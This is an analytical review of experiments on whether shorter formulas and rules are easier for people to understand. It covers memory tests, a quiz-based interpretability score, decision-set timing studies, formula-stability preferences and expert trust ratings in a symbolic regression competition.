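Some methods allow for different readers more simply. *rEGGression* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring formulas, notes that a search can show the whole Pareto front and leave the trade-off to the user. This works if readers differ only in how much complexity they can handle. If they disagree about which formulas are easier, the search may already have discarded a formula that some of them would have found easiest. *Interactive Symbolic Regression through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has experts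 interact repeatedly with the program during the search.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) argue in *Evolving Explanations* that even a fairly small formula can be hard for a specialist without a strong mathematical background. Their method keeps the formula unchanged and varies how it is explained. One language model describes the formula in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. If the two formulas give different results, the first model writes a more detailed description. The descriptions have five levels of detail, from a sentence about the overall trend to an account of every term.

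In 84 per cent of 250 runs, the reconstructed formula matched the original within a small tolerance, usually at one of the two simplest levels. Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. Mayrhuber and colleagues have not yet tested the descriptions on people. A description that lets someone reconstruct a formula contains much the same information as the formula, so a reader who struggles with the symbols may also struggle with the words.

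### When people find longer rules more plausible

Rule learning, another branch of machine learning, offers better evidence on how readers' knowledge affects their preferences. Its models consist of rules such as "if the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous", and its researchers also tend to assume that shorter models are easier to understand. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim tested whether people prefer short rules.

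They generated 158 pairs of rules from four datasets. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. For example, one rule called a mushroom edible if it smelled of anise, and the other required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada rated which rule was more plausible, on a five-point scale. The correlations below are positive if people favoured the longer rule:

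| Subject | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Only the correlations of 0.20, 0.37 and 0.28 differ significantly from zero. People preferred longer rules in two of the four subjects and shorter rules in none. But the mushroom result comes from only ten pairs, and the analysis treats every judgement as a separate data point even though the same people judged several pairs.

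Part of the preference came from misreading the word "and", which narrows down the cases in a rule but adds people to the list in "he invited friends and colleagues". Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with new workers who first had to answer questions about what "and" means in a rule. The preference disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. The questions also excluded many more people (44 per cent failed the mushroom quiz, compared with 13 per cent before), so the second group may have been more careful in general.

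The content of the conditions mattered too. Other workers rated how relevant each condition was, and for cities, the rule whose conditions were rated more relevant tended to seem more plausible, with a correlation of about 0.3. A single relevant condition could be enough to make a rule seem more plausible, and a longer rule has more chances to include one. Which conditions seem relevant depends on what the reader already believes.

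Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe a 2011 study in which familiarity with the subject seemed to reverse the preference. Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models of two datasets. The students found larger models more understandable for data on labour, which they were expected to know about, and smaller ones more understandable for data on contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. In an earlier study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected rules as too short and preferred a model that listed the weight of every attribute, for and against. Such reversals support the case against fixed measures, although the two datasets in the 2011 study may have differed in more than familiarity.

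### Plausible is not the same as understood

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish a model's comprehensibility from its plausibility. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is comprehensible but implausible.

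Their experiments measured only how plausible people found the rules. They deliberately chose topics general enough for everyone to understand the rules, and nobody had to apply one. Huysmans and colleagues measured performance in 2011 and found that people working with larger models answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. These results are compatible because a longer rule can be more plausible even if it is harder to use.

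It is easy to confuse plausibility with understanding. In the later lecture slides *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz reports that people found longer rules more plausible in two of four subjects, and concludes that there is "no evidence that shorter rules are better understood". The experiments did not test understanding, so they could not have provided such evidence.

The clicks in ML-PIE raise a similar problem, because they record only which formula seemed more interpretable. Expert scores, such as those in a symbolic regression competition, can also mix how easy a formula is to understand with whether the expert finds it acceptable. A hydrologist may reject a short formula for river flow because it leaves out rainfall, and accept a longer one that includes it. This preference depends on the hydrologist's knowledge, as this view predicts, but the short formula may still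 be easier to understand.

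## Do people do worse on longer formulas?

People remember long formulas far less often than short ones, but it is less certain that they get more questions about them wrong. In a quiz with 334 respondents, functions such as sines and roots lowered scores much more than extra arithmetic did. Neither the memory test nor the quiz varied length alone, but an experiment on written rules came close to doing so.

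### Ten seconds to memorise a formula

In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, Icke and Rosenberg (2012) studied formulas because they wanted to use them as scatterplot axes. Plotting combinations of variables sometimes separates groups of data points more clearly than plotting the variables themselves, but this helps little if nobody can tell what the axes mean.

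The 20 participants had graduate degrees or were studying for them, in fields from physics to accounting. Each saw 30 expressions, one at a time, for ten seconds. When an expression disappeared, they wrote it down from memory with a tablet pen. They also rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). The first five expressions only gave participants a sense of the range, and Icke and Rosenberg analysed the other 25. These combined up to five variables with numbers, arithmetic, logarithms, roots, exponentials and powers. Division appeared as a slash, because a fraction bar would have made the structure easier to see.

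The table groups the 25 expressions by size, counting x² as two symbols (the variable and the squaring). The third column shows the total number of correct answers for each group.

| Size | Expressions | Recalled correctly | Median difficulty ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | 9 | 95% | 0 to 0.30 |
| 8 to 10 | 6 | 53% | 0.38 to 0.63 |
| 11 to 12 | 6 | 37% | 0.38 to 0.75 |
| 16 to 19 | 4 | 4% | 0.64 to 0.88 |

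The number of operators, including functions, explains 80 per cent of the variation in the expressions' median ratings when it is the only predictor. Size explains 79 per cent, the number of variables and constants 66 per cent, and depth 65 per cent. Because these figures are based on medians, they leave out any disagreement between participants.

Part of the decline in recall comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if any symbol was wrong. If people had a 95 per cent chance of remembering each symbol, whatever the expression's length, they would reproduce 77 per cent of five-symbol expressions perfectly but only 38 per cent of 19-symbol ones. The actual decline was much steeper, from 93 per cent for five symbols to 8 per cent for 19. So each symbol was harder to remember in longer expressions, at least when people had ten seconds to read the expression.

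### Expressions of the same size

Size can't explain why expressions of equal length produced different results. Of the three expressions with 11 symbols, these two differ most in recall:

- log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x), which 12 of the 20 participants recalled and which has a rating of 0.375
- (t × x)/u − (y − z)/x, which 2 participants recalled and which has a rating of 0.625

Counting operators makes the prediction worse, because the expression with the logarithms has seven and the other has five. A more likely explanation is that a reader can remember the logarithmic expression as four logarithms and a sequence of letters. The other expression has no repeated pattern, and the reader has to remember where its brackets go.

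Icke and Rosenberg therefore also counted "blocks", the distinguishable parts of an expression. They count four blocks of two symbols each in the expression with the logarithms, and two blocks of five symbols each in the other. They then fitted a model with four predictors (coefficients rounded here):

rating = 0.215 + 0.085 × depth + 0.090 × size − 0.257 × blocks − 0.101 × average block size

The model's predictions correlate at 0.96 with the actual ratings, which corresponds to 92 per cent of the variation. For the two expressions above, it predicts 0.40 and 0.53, which puts them in the right order but gives only about half the real difference. According to the model, a short extra term also makes a formula hardly any harder to read. Adding "+ log(z)" to a sum of logarithms adds three symbols, which raise the predicted rating by 0.27, and one block, which lowers it by 0.26.

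A model with five numbers fitted to only 25 expressions is a weak basis for such conclusions. The depths are also inconsistent. Icke and Rosenberg give both log(x) and log(t) + log(u) a depth of 2, although the plus sign adds a level to the tree.

Icke and Rosenberg conclude that people find longer and more nested expressions harder to interpret, but nesting did not make every expression hard. Nineteen participants recalled e^√(log(t²)), which has five symbols and four nested operations, and its rating was 0.25. The figures were the same for t + (x × z), which also has five symbols. Yet the rule by Kommenda and colleagues gives t + (x × z) a complexity of 11 and the nested expression a complexity with 78 digits. Only one participant recalled 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x, a plain weighted sum with 19 symbols.

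### Remembering without understanding

The expression with the four logarithms shows that a memory test is a poor measure of understanding. Because log(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, it cancels, and the expression equals log(y) − log(t). A participant could reproduce all 11 symbols without noticing this, while one who noticed it and wrote down the shorter version would probably get no credit.

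The ratings do concern understanding, but an expression's difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people failed to reproduce it. Icke and Rosenberg take this as a sign that the ratings were consistent with what people could do. It may also mean that participants, who had to memorise every expression, mostly rated how hard it was to memorise.

### A quiz on random formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked people questions about formulas instead of making them memorise the symbols. They wanted to use the answers to build a measure that could replace size in searches for formulas, and they later ran searches with it.

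A program generated 1,000 random formulas with a depth of up to 4. They contained up to four variables, whole numbers from 0 to 10, 3.14 and 6.28, arithmetic, powers, roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered eight randomly chosen questions with four options each, and stated their confidence in each answer on a scale from 1 to 4. Half the questions were about outputs. One example is to find the option closest to the value of

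(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

for x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The other options were −410, 410 and −20.5, so a rough estimate with the right sign was enough. Some output questions instead asked people to pick the correct graph of a formula with one variable.

The other half of the questions were about how a formula behaves. One asked whether 5 times the square root of sin(x − 3.14) is bounded and always defined as x goes from −1 to 1. It is bounded, because a sine never exceeds 1. But it is not always defined, because the sine is negative when x is positive, and a negative number has no real square root.

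Virgolin and colleagues present the output questions as a test of simulatability and the behaviour questions as a test of decomposability. The second label fits less well, because decomposability is about whether a formula's parts have a meaning, and the parts of a random formula have none. The behaviour questions instead test whether a reader can foresee what a formula does.

The researchers advertised the quiz to research groups and university departments, on Twitter and in a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. In about 35 days, 334 people gave 2,672 answers.

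### The fitted score

Virgolin and colleagues turned the answers into a score in four steps:

1. They described each formula by four numbers: its size, the number of operations, the number of non-arithmetic operations, and the number of times one non-arithmetic operation is applied directly to another.
2. They grouped all answers about formulas with the same four numbers. After they dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, 73 groups remained.
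3. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 80 per cent of the answers were correct and the average confidence was two-thirds, the result was 53 per cent.
4. They fitted a linear model that predicts this result from the four numbers.

The model is

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive non-arithmetic compositions

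where a higher score means an easier formula. For formulas A and B from the earlier sections, it gives these results:

| | A: sin(sin(x)) | B: 2x + 3y + z |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 | 9 |
| Operations | 2 | 4 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 2 | 0 |
| Consecutive non-arithmetic compositions | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 66.2 | 75.3 |

The score thus ranks B as easier than A, the reverse of the ranking by size. B would still score slightly higher than A if it gained ten more variables, whereas under Kommenda's rule it would match A after gaining one.

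The weight of 0.2 on size may look like evidence that length hardly matters, but one can't interpret it on its own. Every arithmetic operation adds an operand as well as an operator, so the size of a formula rises with the number of operations. For any formula without powers,

size = 2 × operations − non-arithmetic operations + 1

If two of these numbers are known, the third follows. Only formulas with powers allow a statistical model to separate their effects, so the model can move weight from one number to another without changing its predictions much. Substituting the equation into the score gives an equivalent version for formulas without powers:

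score = 78.9 − 0.9 × operations − 3.2 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive non-arithmetic compositions

An extra arithmetic step with its operand, such as adding a variable, therefore lowers the score by 0.9. Taking the sine of a variable or a sum lowers it by 4.1. Taking the sine of another function lowers it by 8.6, about as much as nine or ten extra arithmetic steps.

These comparisons are more reliable than the separate weights because they don't depend on how the model divides the effect between size and operations. But the model is linear, so each additional step adds the same difficulty in it, even though a tenth term might be harder to handle than a third.

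### How much weight the score can bear

When the model predicted each group of formulas from the other 72, its R² was 0.545, so it accounts for only a little more than half of the variation between groups. It predicts single formulas less well. Virgolin and colleagues name the small number of respondents, and the resulting small dataset, as a clear limitation.

The score also combines accuracy and confidence, which can change separately. Respondents who answer 90 per cent of questions about one type of formula correctly with an average confidence of 0.6 score 54 per cent, the same as if they answered 60 per cent correctly with an average confidence of 0.9. Part of the penalty on sines and roots may therefore reflect respondents who were right but unsure. This matters when the aim is to predict errors, although a formula that leaves readers unsure is arguably less clear to them.

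Length could make little difference on some of the questions. A person can tell without calculation that 2x + 3y + z is bounded and always defined as x goes from −1 to 1, and could still do so if the sum had 20 more terms. If the formula contains a root, the reader has to check the sign of the expression inside it. The model treats questions about outputs and questions about behaviour as equally good tests of interpretability, so it can't show whether length matters more for outputs.

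Random formulas allowed many combinations to be tested, but readers could not benefit from recognising a meaningful formula, such as e^(−x) cos(6x) for the damped pendulum. The score adds complexity for both the exponential and the cosine as though they were unfamiliar.

The respondents were also not typical of everyone who might read a formula. Many of the recruitment channels reached people who work with mathematics or enjoy it, and some levels of expertise were better represented than others. Virgolin and colleagues had too few respondents to fit separate models for experts and beginners. For beginners, the score could understate the penalty for functions, since someone who has never used a sine might find A impossible but B only tedious.

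### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The table applies the quiz-based score to four expressions from the memory test. The quiz contained no logarithms or exponentials, so these scores are extrapolations and only illustrate how differently the two studies treat length.

| Expression | Size | Recalled by | Difficulty rating | Quiz-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 11 | 12 of 20 | 0.375 | 59.8 |
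| (t × x)/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 2 of 20 | 0.625 | 74.4 |
| e^√(log(t²)) | 5 | 19 of 20 | 0.25 | 49.0 |
| 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x | 19 | 1 of 20 | 0.75 | 70.8 |

The expressions that people recalled best have the lowest scores, but recalling an expression is different from calculating its value. To recall a weighted sum, a person has to remember which number belongs to which variable, whereas to calculate it they only have to read each number and multiply. The nested expression is easy to remember as a short list of names, but its value at t = 3 is hard to work out without a calculator.

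The results also depend on the range of formulas tested. In the memory test, size ranged from 2 to 19, and the longest formulas also had the most operators and often the deepest trees, so almost any measure of complexity would have predicted the ratings fairly well. The quiz limited depth to 4 but included many combinations of functions, so it was better suited to comparing operators than to measuring the effect of very long formulas.

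The two statistics also measure different things, so both could come from a single dataset. The 79 per cent for size in the memory test comes from an analysis with size as the only predictor, so it includes the effects of everything that grows with size. The weight of 0.2 in the quiz is the effect of one more symbol when the other three numbers stay the same.

Finally, the quiz measured correct answers and confidence but not time. A person who has to add ten terms instead of three may take much longer and still choose the right option, and the score would not reflect the extra time.

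### Changing one kind of complexity at a time

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured response time. They studied decision sets, which are lists of independent rules, rather than formulas. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the person is grumpy. Because they wrote the rules by hand, they could change one kind of complexity while keeping the others largely constant.

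They varied:

- the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's outcome (2 or 5)
- the number of intermediate concepts (1, 3 or 5), each a combination of conditions that appears in several rules
- how often the relevant conditions appear in the rules (2 to 5 times)

They call the intermediate concepts "cognitive chunks", after the psychologist George Miller's argument that people can keep about seven items in mind but can group smaller items into larger ones. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Half of the rule sets with chunks named each chunk and defined it on its own line, while the other half spelled out the conditions every time.

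Every rule set concerned the food or medicine of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. For each question, they had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a suggested recommendation, or decide whether changing one condition would change the result of that check.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. They excluded more than half, mainly for failing the practice questions, and analysed the remaining 367. The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers:

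| Change to the rules | Medicine | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each outcome | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| One more appearance of the relevant conditions | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |

Intermediate concepts slowed people most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds. Repeating conditions had no statistically significant effect on time. The effects of rules and outcome terms were significant in only one of the two settings. Lage and colleagues identify it as the recipe setting in their text, but in their table the significant p-values are for the medical setting.

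The comparison between rules and concepts is slightly uneven, because readers can skip a rule whose conditions don't apply, but the researchers designed the questions to require every concept. The result may therefore mean that necessary steps take more time than text readers can skip. If so, length should matter more in formulas than in decision sets, because every symbol in an ordinary formula is used in every calculation.

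An experiment on algebra also suggests that problems are harder when they require more steps. In *Icon Familiarity Affects the Performance of Complex Cognitive Tasks*, participants solved equations less accurately and more slowly when the solution took two steps instead of one. They did better when they had no icons to substitute, and better with familiar icons than with unfamiliar ones.

This fits the surprising result in the last row of the table on decision sets. Naming a concept shortens the rules that use it, but people answered faster when the rules spelled the concept out. Lage and colleagues suggest that names may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones. The same problem could arise when a new variable replaces r cos φ in Washburn's formula.

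It is not settled which kind of complexity slows people most. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier round of experiments by largely the same researchers, found that adding lines increased response time the most. In that round too, people took longer when concepts were named than when they were spelled out.

### More time or more mistakes

None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people took longer over hard questions instead of getting them wrong. Their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), describes pilot studies in which participants had to answer quickly or within a time limit. Accuracy was much lower in those studies because people guessed as the time ran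 out.

The memory test and the quiz fit this pattern. Participants in the memory test had only ten seconds to read, so they couldn't take more time over a longer expression and made more mistakes instead. The quiz didn't score time, so it may have missed some of the effect of length. But length can also reduce accuracy in tasks that don't test memory. Lage and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment on house prices, people simulated longer models less accurately. That experiment used linear models with two or eight inputs, which differ in length but not in their kinds of operation.

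Ratings depend less on the time allowed. In the decision-set experiments, people rated the rules as harder to use when there were more rules, longer outcomes or more concepts, even though their accuracy did not change significantly. However, Lage and colleagues warn that online workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, so they may simply dislike anything that takes longer. The technical report also leaves open whether the same principles apply to regression models, the class of models that predict numbers, which includes formulas.

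### Studies that found no effect of length

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time. For example, a formula can require a robot to reach one place within a certain period and avoid another throughout. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases, deciding whether every plan that satisfied a formula would win a game of capture the flag. The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols and a depth of 2 to 4.

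Neither the number of symbols in a formula nor its depth significantly predicted whether people answered correctly. Familiarity with formal methods did, although its correlation with a person's total score was modest, at 0.28. Translating the formulas into English or presenting them as decision trees made no significant difference.

This is evidence against a simple effect of length, but participants got only 45 per cent of the cases right, and guessing among the three possible answers would give about a third. People who already struggle with the shortest formulas can't do much worse on the longest ones. Even the shortest had 17 symbols, roughly the length at which no participant in the memory test could reproduce an expression.

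The task also requires participants to notice what a formula leaves out. If a short formula doesn't require the robot to stay away from its opponents, it allows losing plans that an extra condition could rule out. Participants were much better at recognising formulas that guaranteed a win than formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues attribute this to participants' bias towards accepting the formulas they were shown.

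They also searched for papers that describe temporal logic as interpretable and found 25. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's authors.

Very easy questions can also hide an effect of length. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared an equation with three simplified rules for predicting loan outcomes and fraud. Whichever version they saw, participants correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92 to 100 per cent of answers. They still found all three rules easier to understand than the equation, on both datasets.

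## Which formula do people choose when lengths are similar?

Yu and colleagues asked 108 volunteers to choose between pairs of formulas that were equally long and equally accurate. About 70 per cent of the time, the volunteers chose the formula with the lower EIC, which amplifies rounding error less. If length alone determined how easy a formula is to understand, they should have had no consistent preference. Something else therefore influenced them, though it may not have been sensitivity to rounding error.

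### The matched pairs

Yu and colleagues collected formulas that search programs had found for 19 problems with one or two input variables and no known true formula. They selected 172 pairs in which the two formulas differed by at most 2 symbols and at most 0.02 in R², but by at least 2 in EIC. This EIC difference means that one formula amplified rounding error at least a hundred times as strongly as the other. At least one formula in each pair had an R² above 0.85.

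The volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Each received ten random pairs of formulas and picked the formula they found more interpretable in every pair. They saw a plot, a description of the dataset, and both formulas with their R² and complexity, but not their EIC.

The paper's main example, two equally accurate formulas with 20 symbols each, shows the kind of contrast involved. The unstable one consists of a straight line, 15 − 2.3x, and a complicated term that contains a sine of a sine of cot(−290x). The other is a sum:

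9.3 + 0.37e^(0.98x) + 0.63x − x² + 5 cos x

A reader can sketch the five parts of the sum separately and add them up, but can't do this with the nested formula. Its cotangent becomes infinite about 92 times between x = 0 and x = 1, and near each of those points the sine around it oscillates faster and faster without limit. Yu and colleagues say that the sum "aligns well with scientific intuition". The sum is easier to picture, but neither formula reveals much about the process that produced the data.

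### How strong was the preference?

The volunteers favoured the more stable formula in 69.8 per cent of judgements, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 67 to 73 per cent. This result is based on 870 valid judgements out of 1,080 according to the main text, but 840 according to the appendix. The lower number fits better with the appendix's average of 4.9 judgements per pair. Yu and colleagues discarded responses that took less than 60 seconds. If they removed whole questionnaires, which would explain why both totals are multiples of ten, the result comes from 84 or 87 people, not 108.

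The researchers also measured how much people agreed about the same pair, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.37, so two people who judged the same pair chose the same formula about 70 per cent of the time. If everyone had had a 70 per cent chance of choosing the stable formula in every pair, two people would have agreed only 58 per cent of the time. The preference must therefore have been much stronger in some pairs than in others, and in some pairs probably about half the people or more preferred the less stable formula.

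This agreement also affects the confidence interval, which seems to have been calculated as if every judgement were independent. Five people who judge the same pair provide less information than five people who judge different pairs. A rough correction widens the interval to 65–75 per cent, which is still far above the 50 per cent expected if people had no preference.

The figure of 70 per cent applies only to pairs with a large difference in stability. To select the pairs, Yu and colleagues minimised

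(difference in complexity)² + (difference in R²)² − (difference in EIC)²

within the limits above. A pair with an EIC difference of 5 and a length difference of 2 scores 4 − 25 = −21, so it beats a pair of equal length with an EIC difference of 4, which scores −16. The rule thus favours extreme cases. By comparison, the average EIC of PySR's formulas is only about 1 higher than that of known physical laws, half the smallest difference in the study. People might have a much weaker preference between neighbouring formulas on a Pareto front, or none.

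Even with such large differences, people chose the less stable formula in three out of ten judgements. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that stability is "a critical prerequisite" for a formula to seem interpretable.

### Stability, nesting or a smooth curve

Yu and colleagues matched the formulas on length and accuracy, but not on which functions they contain or how those functions are nested. In the example pair, only the unstable formula has nested functions. The score based on the 334-person quiz penalises nesting, so it would also rank the sum as easier, even though it ignores rounding error. If many of the 172 pairs were like this one, the volunteers may simply have disliked nested functions.

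Two short formulas show how one could separate these explanations. The temperature conversion T − 273.15 and sin(sin(x)) both have three symbols, but the subtraction can have a much higher EIC than the nested sines when the temperature is close to freezing. If people respond to stability, they should find the nested sines more interpretable, but probably few would. A study could test a range of pairs like this, in which the more stable formula is the nested one. Yu and colleagues could also check whether EIC still predicts people's choices in their existing data when both formulas are equally nested.

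The plots may also explain people's choices. Yu and colleagues limited the study to one or two input variables so that people could see how the formulas behave, and they describe the choices as based on "visualized behavior and mathematical form". A formula with a rapidly oscillating term can produce a jagged curve, and someone might reject it for that reason without reading the symbols. That would be a sensible judgement about the model, but it would show little about which formula is easier to read. People would not have a plot like this for a formula with five or ten variables.

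Finally, the volunteers did not have to use the formulas to calculate an output, predict the effect of changing an input or explain what a term meant. ML-PIE has the same limitation, because its students also clicked on the formula that seemed more interpretable. Nested functions were also harder in the quiz with 334 people, which did test performance. This makes it more plausible that the volunteers' preference reflects a real difference in difficulty, at least for the pairs that differ in nesting.

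### Language models as judges

Yu and colleagues gave the same pairs to two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, and told them to act as experts in the subject. The prompt contained the dataset's background, some data points, the two formulas, and their R² and complexity. Each model judged every pair five times, because its answers can vary between runs. The models chose the more stable formula in 72.19 per cent of cases.

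Yu and colleagues call this independent corroboration of the human result, but they compare only the overall percentages. These are close, yet the models and the people may not have chosen the same formulas. If all they shared was the general preference for stable formulas, a model and a person would agree on only 59 per cent of pairs. A better test would compare the choices pair by pair and check whether the models were also less certain about the pairs that divided people.

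The models' choices are also not independent of people's, because the models were trained on text that people wrote. That text contains far more sums of familiar functions than sines of sines of cotangents, so a model may choose the sum because it is conventional. Human readers may do the same, but a model's choice gives no information about how much effort a formula requires of a person.

The models received data points as text instead of a plot and still preferred the stable formulas. This helps to interpret the human result because it suggests that the symbols alone can produce the preference, though only in the models. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so newer models may judge differently.

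### One expert's trust in COVID-19 forecasts

The organisers of a 2022 symbolic regression competition asked a specialist to judge formulas from her field. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition, and *SRBench++* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) presents the same tests as a benchmark. One part of the competition used artificial data with known formulas, and the other used daily COVID-19 figures from New York state between August 2020 and April 2022.

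For the COVID-19 part, each program had to find formulas that forecast cases, hospitalisations and deaths 14 days ahead from the previous 14 days of data. The organisers chose these periods after asking the expert what would be useful. They ran every program ten times on each task and, according to both papers, showed her the formula with the highest R² on the test data, although under the rules she should have seen the one with median accuracy. She therefore seems to have judged each program's best result rather than a typical one.

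The expert was Maimuna Majumder, an infectious disease researcher and one of the organisers. She rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. Her screen showed the formula, the name of the program, the R², a simplicity score and two plots comparing the forecasts with the real figures.

Size could affect the outcome in two ways. Majumder saw the simplicity score before she gave her rating, and the organisers then combined her rating with simplicity and accuracy. The simplicity score is

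−log₅(number of nodes), rounded to one decimal place

after SymPy has simplified the formula. A formula with 5 nodes scores −1 and one with 25 nodes scores −2. Small differences matter only for short formulas: 4 nodes score better than 5, but 85 and 90 nodes both score −2.8.

The papers describe the final result as the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust. The published scores go up to 5.75, which would be impossible if accuracy, simplicity or trust were entered as an R², which is at most 1. The organisers must therefore have combined ranks, as they did in the artificial part, where a higher rank is better. A single poor rank lowers a harmonic mean sharply. With eight programs, one ranked 8 (the best) for accuracy and trust but 2 for simplicity would score 4, while one ranked 5 for all three would score 5. The program whose formulas the expert trusted most could therefore lose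 because its formulas were long.

SRBench published these results:

| Program | Place with artificial data | Place with COVID-19 data | COVID-19 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| uDSR | 3 | 1 | 5.75 |
| QLattice | 1 | 2 | 5.21 |
| geneticengine | 7 | 3 | 4.99 |
| Operon | 4 | 4 | 4.80 |
| Bingo | 5 | 5 | 4.66 |
| PySR | 2 | 6 | 4.17 |
| PS-Tree | 9 | 7 | 3.15 |
| E2ET | 6 | 8 | 2.72 |

The papers report only the combined scores, so they do not show whether Majumder trusted short formulas more than long ones of similar accuracy. The places in the table offer weak hints at best, because accuracy also counted towards every place, and a program that finds short formulas for one dataset may find long ones for another. PySR was among the three programs with the simplest formulas on the artificial data but came sixth on the COVID-19 data. Operon came fourth in both parts, although *GECCO2022 Symbolic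 Regression Competition*, Burlacu's 2023 analysis of Operon's entry, calls its formulas "exceedingly complex".

The winning program, uDSR, produced a linear formula with one interaction between variables, which de Franca and colleagues describe as plausible and comparatively simple. The expert may have favoured the simpler formula, but simplicity was also part of the score, so it is unsurprising that a simple formula won.

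A trust rating also reflects more than understanding. Majumder could see how closely each forecast followed the real figures, so she may have trusted a formula because its forecasts were accurate. She was also the only judge, so her ratings don't show whether other epidemiologists would have agreed.

### What the organisers thought about size

The SRBench competition rules allow the expert to prefer a longer formula because of its parts. Their example compares a medical formula that contains the body mass index with one that contains atan(log(√age)/height). A doctor would recognise the index but not know what to do with the arctangent. The example shows that familiar parts matter, but the familiar part is also the shorter one. The index, weight divided by height squared, has four nodes if squaring counts as one operation, while the arctangent expression has six.

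A better example appears in both papers. De Franca and colleagues compare f(g(h(x))), which has four nodes, with f(x) + h(x) × g(x), which has eight. They think the longer expression can be easier to reason about because the reader can consider each function of x separately. Their view agrees with the preference in the EIC study, but the organisers did not test it on anyone.

They also found it difficult to get reliable judgements from an expert. An expert has to decide what "interpretable" means to her before she can compare formulas, and her standard may shift as she sees more of them. Comparing formulas in pairs would reduce this problem but take much more work. Eight programs and three tasks give 24 formulas to rate, but 84 pairs to compare. Her ratings also apply only to the formulas she saw, so developers of a new program cannot find out how she would have rated theirs.

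The organisers changed the format for the next competition, Cava Lab's *Symbolic Regression GECCO Competition*, held in 2023. In the interpretability part, teams submitted a written analysis along with their formulas, and a jury scored both. Under the rules, a large model with a very good interpretation could beat a small one with a weaker interpretation. The winning team of four, from the University of Wellington, had come sixth of ten in the part that scored accuracy and simplicity, but the two parts used different data. The jury also considered how well the teams described their methods, so a high score may reflect a well-written analysis more than a readable formula.

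### Several short expressions or one long one

Naming some parts of a formula can also make it easier to read without changing what it calculates. In *A readability metric for computer-generated mathematics*, MacHaffie, McLeod and colleagues wanted to know when this helps. Their geometry software produced algebraic expressions too cumbersome to use, and they needed a measure to guide the software towards more readable ones.

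The paper is undated but probably comes from about 1994 or soon after, long before most research on interpretable machine learning. Its most recent reference is from 1992, and its grant number begins with 94. Those two digits appear to indicate the year, because an earlier National Science Foundation grant to the same company, Saltire Software, has a number beginning with 91 and belongs to the 1991 fiscal year.

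The participants were 189 students, 120 studying engineering and 69 taking advanced algebra at community colleges. They filled in a questionnaire about which versions of an expression they preferred. One example offered a single expression with 19 terms and an equivalent system of four lines with 5, 3, 3 and 4 terms, counting every number and variable except exponents. Three of the lines defined intermediate variables, which the remaining line used. Of the students, 71 per cent chose the system, 23 per cent chose the single expression, and 7 per cent found them about equal.

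MacHaffie and colleagues summarise their result as a preference for a longer sequence of simple expressions over a shorter sequence of complex ones, where length is the number of lines. In the example, the four lines contain 15 terms in total, fewer than the 19 in the single expression, probably because a named part has to be written out only once. A symbol count could therefore also favour the four lines, depending on whether it includes the names being defined. But the students preferred fewer lines when the intermediate expressions were trivial.

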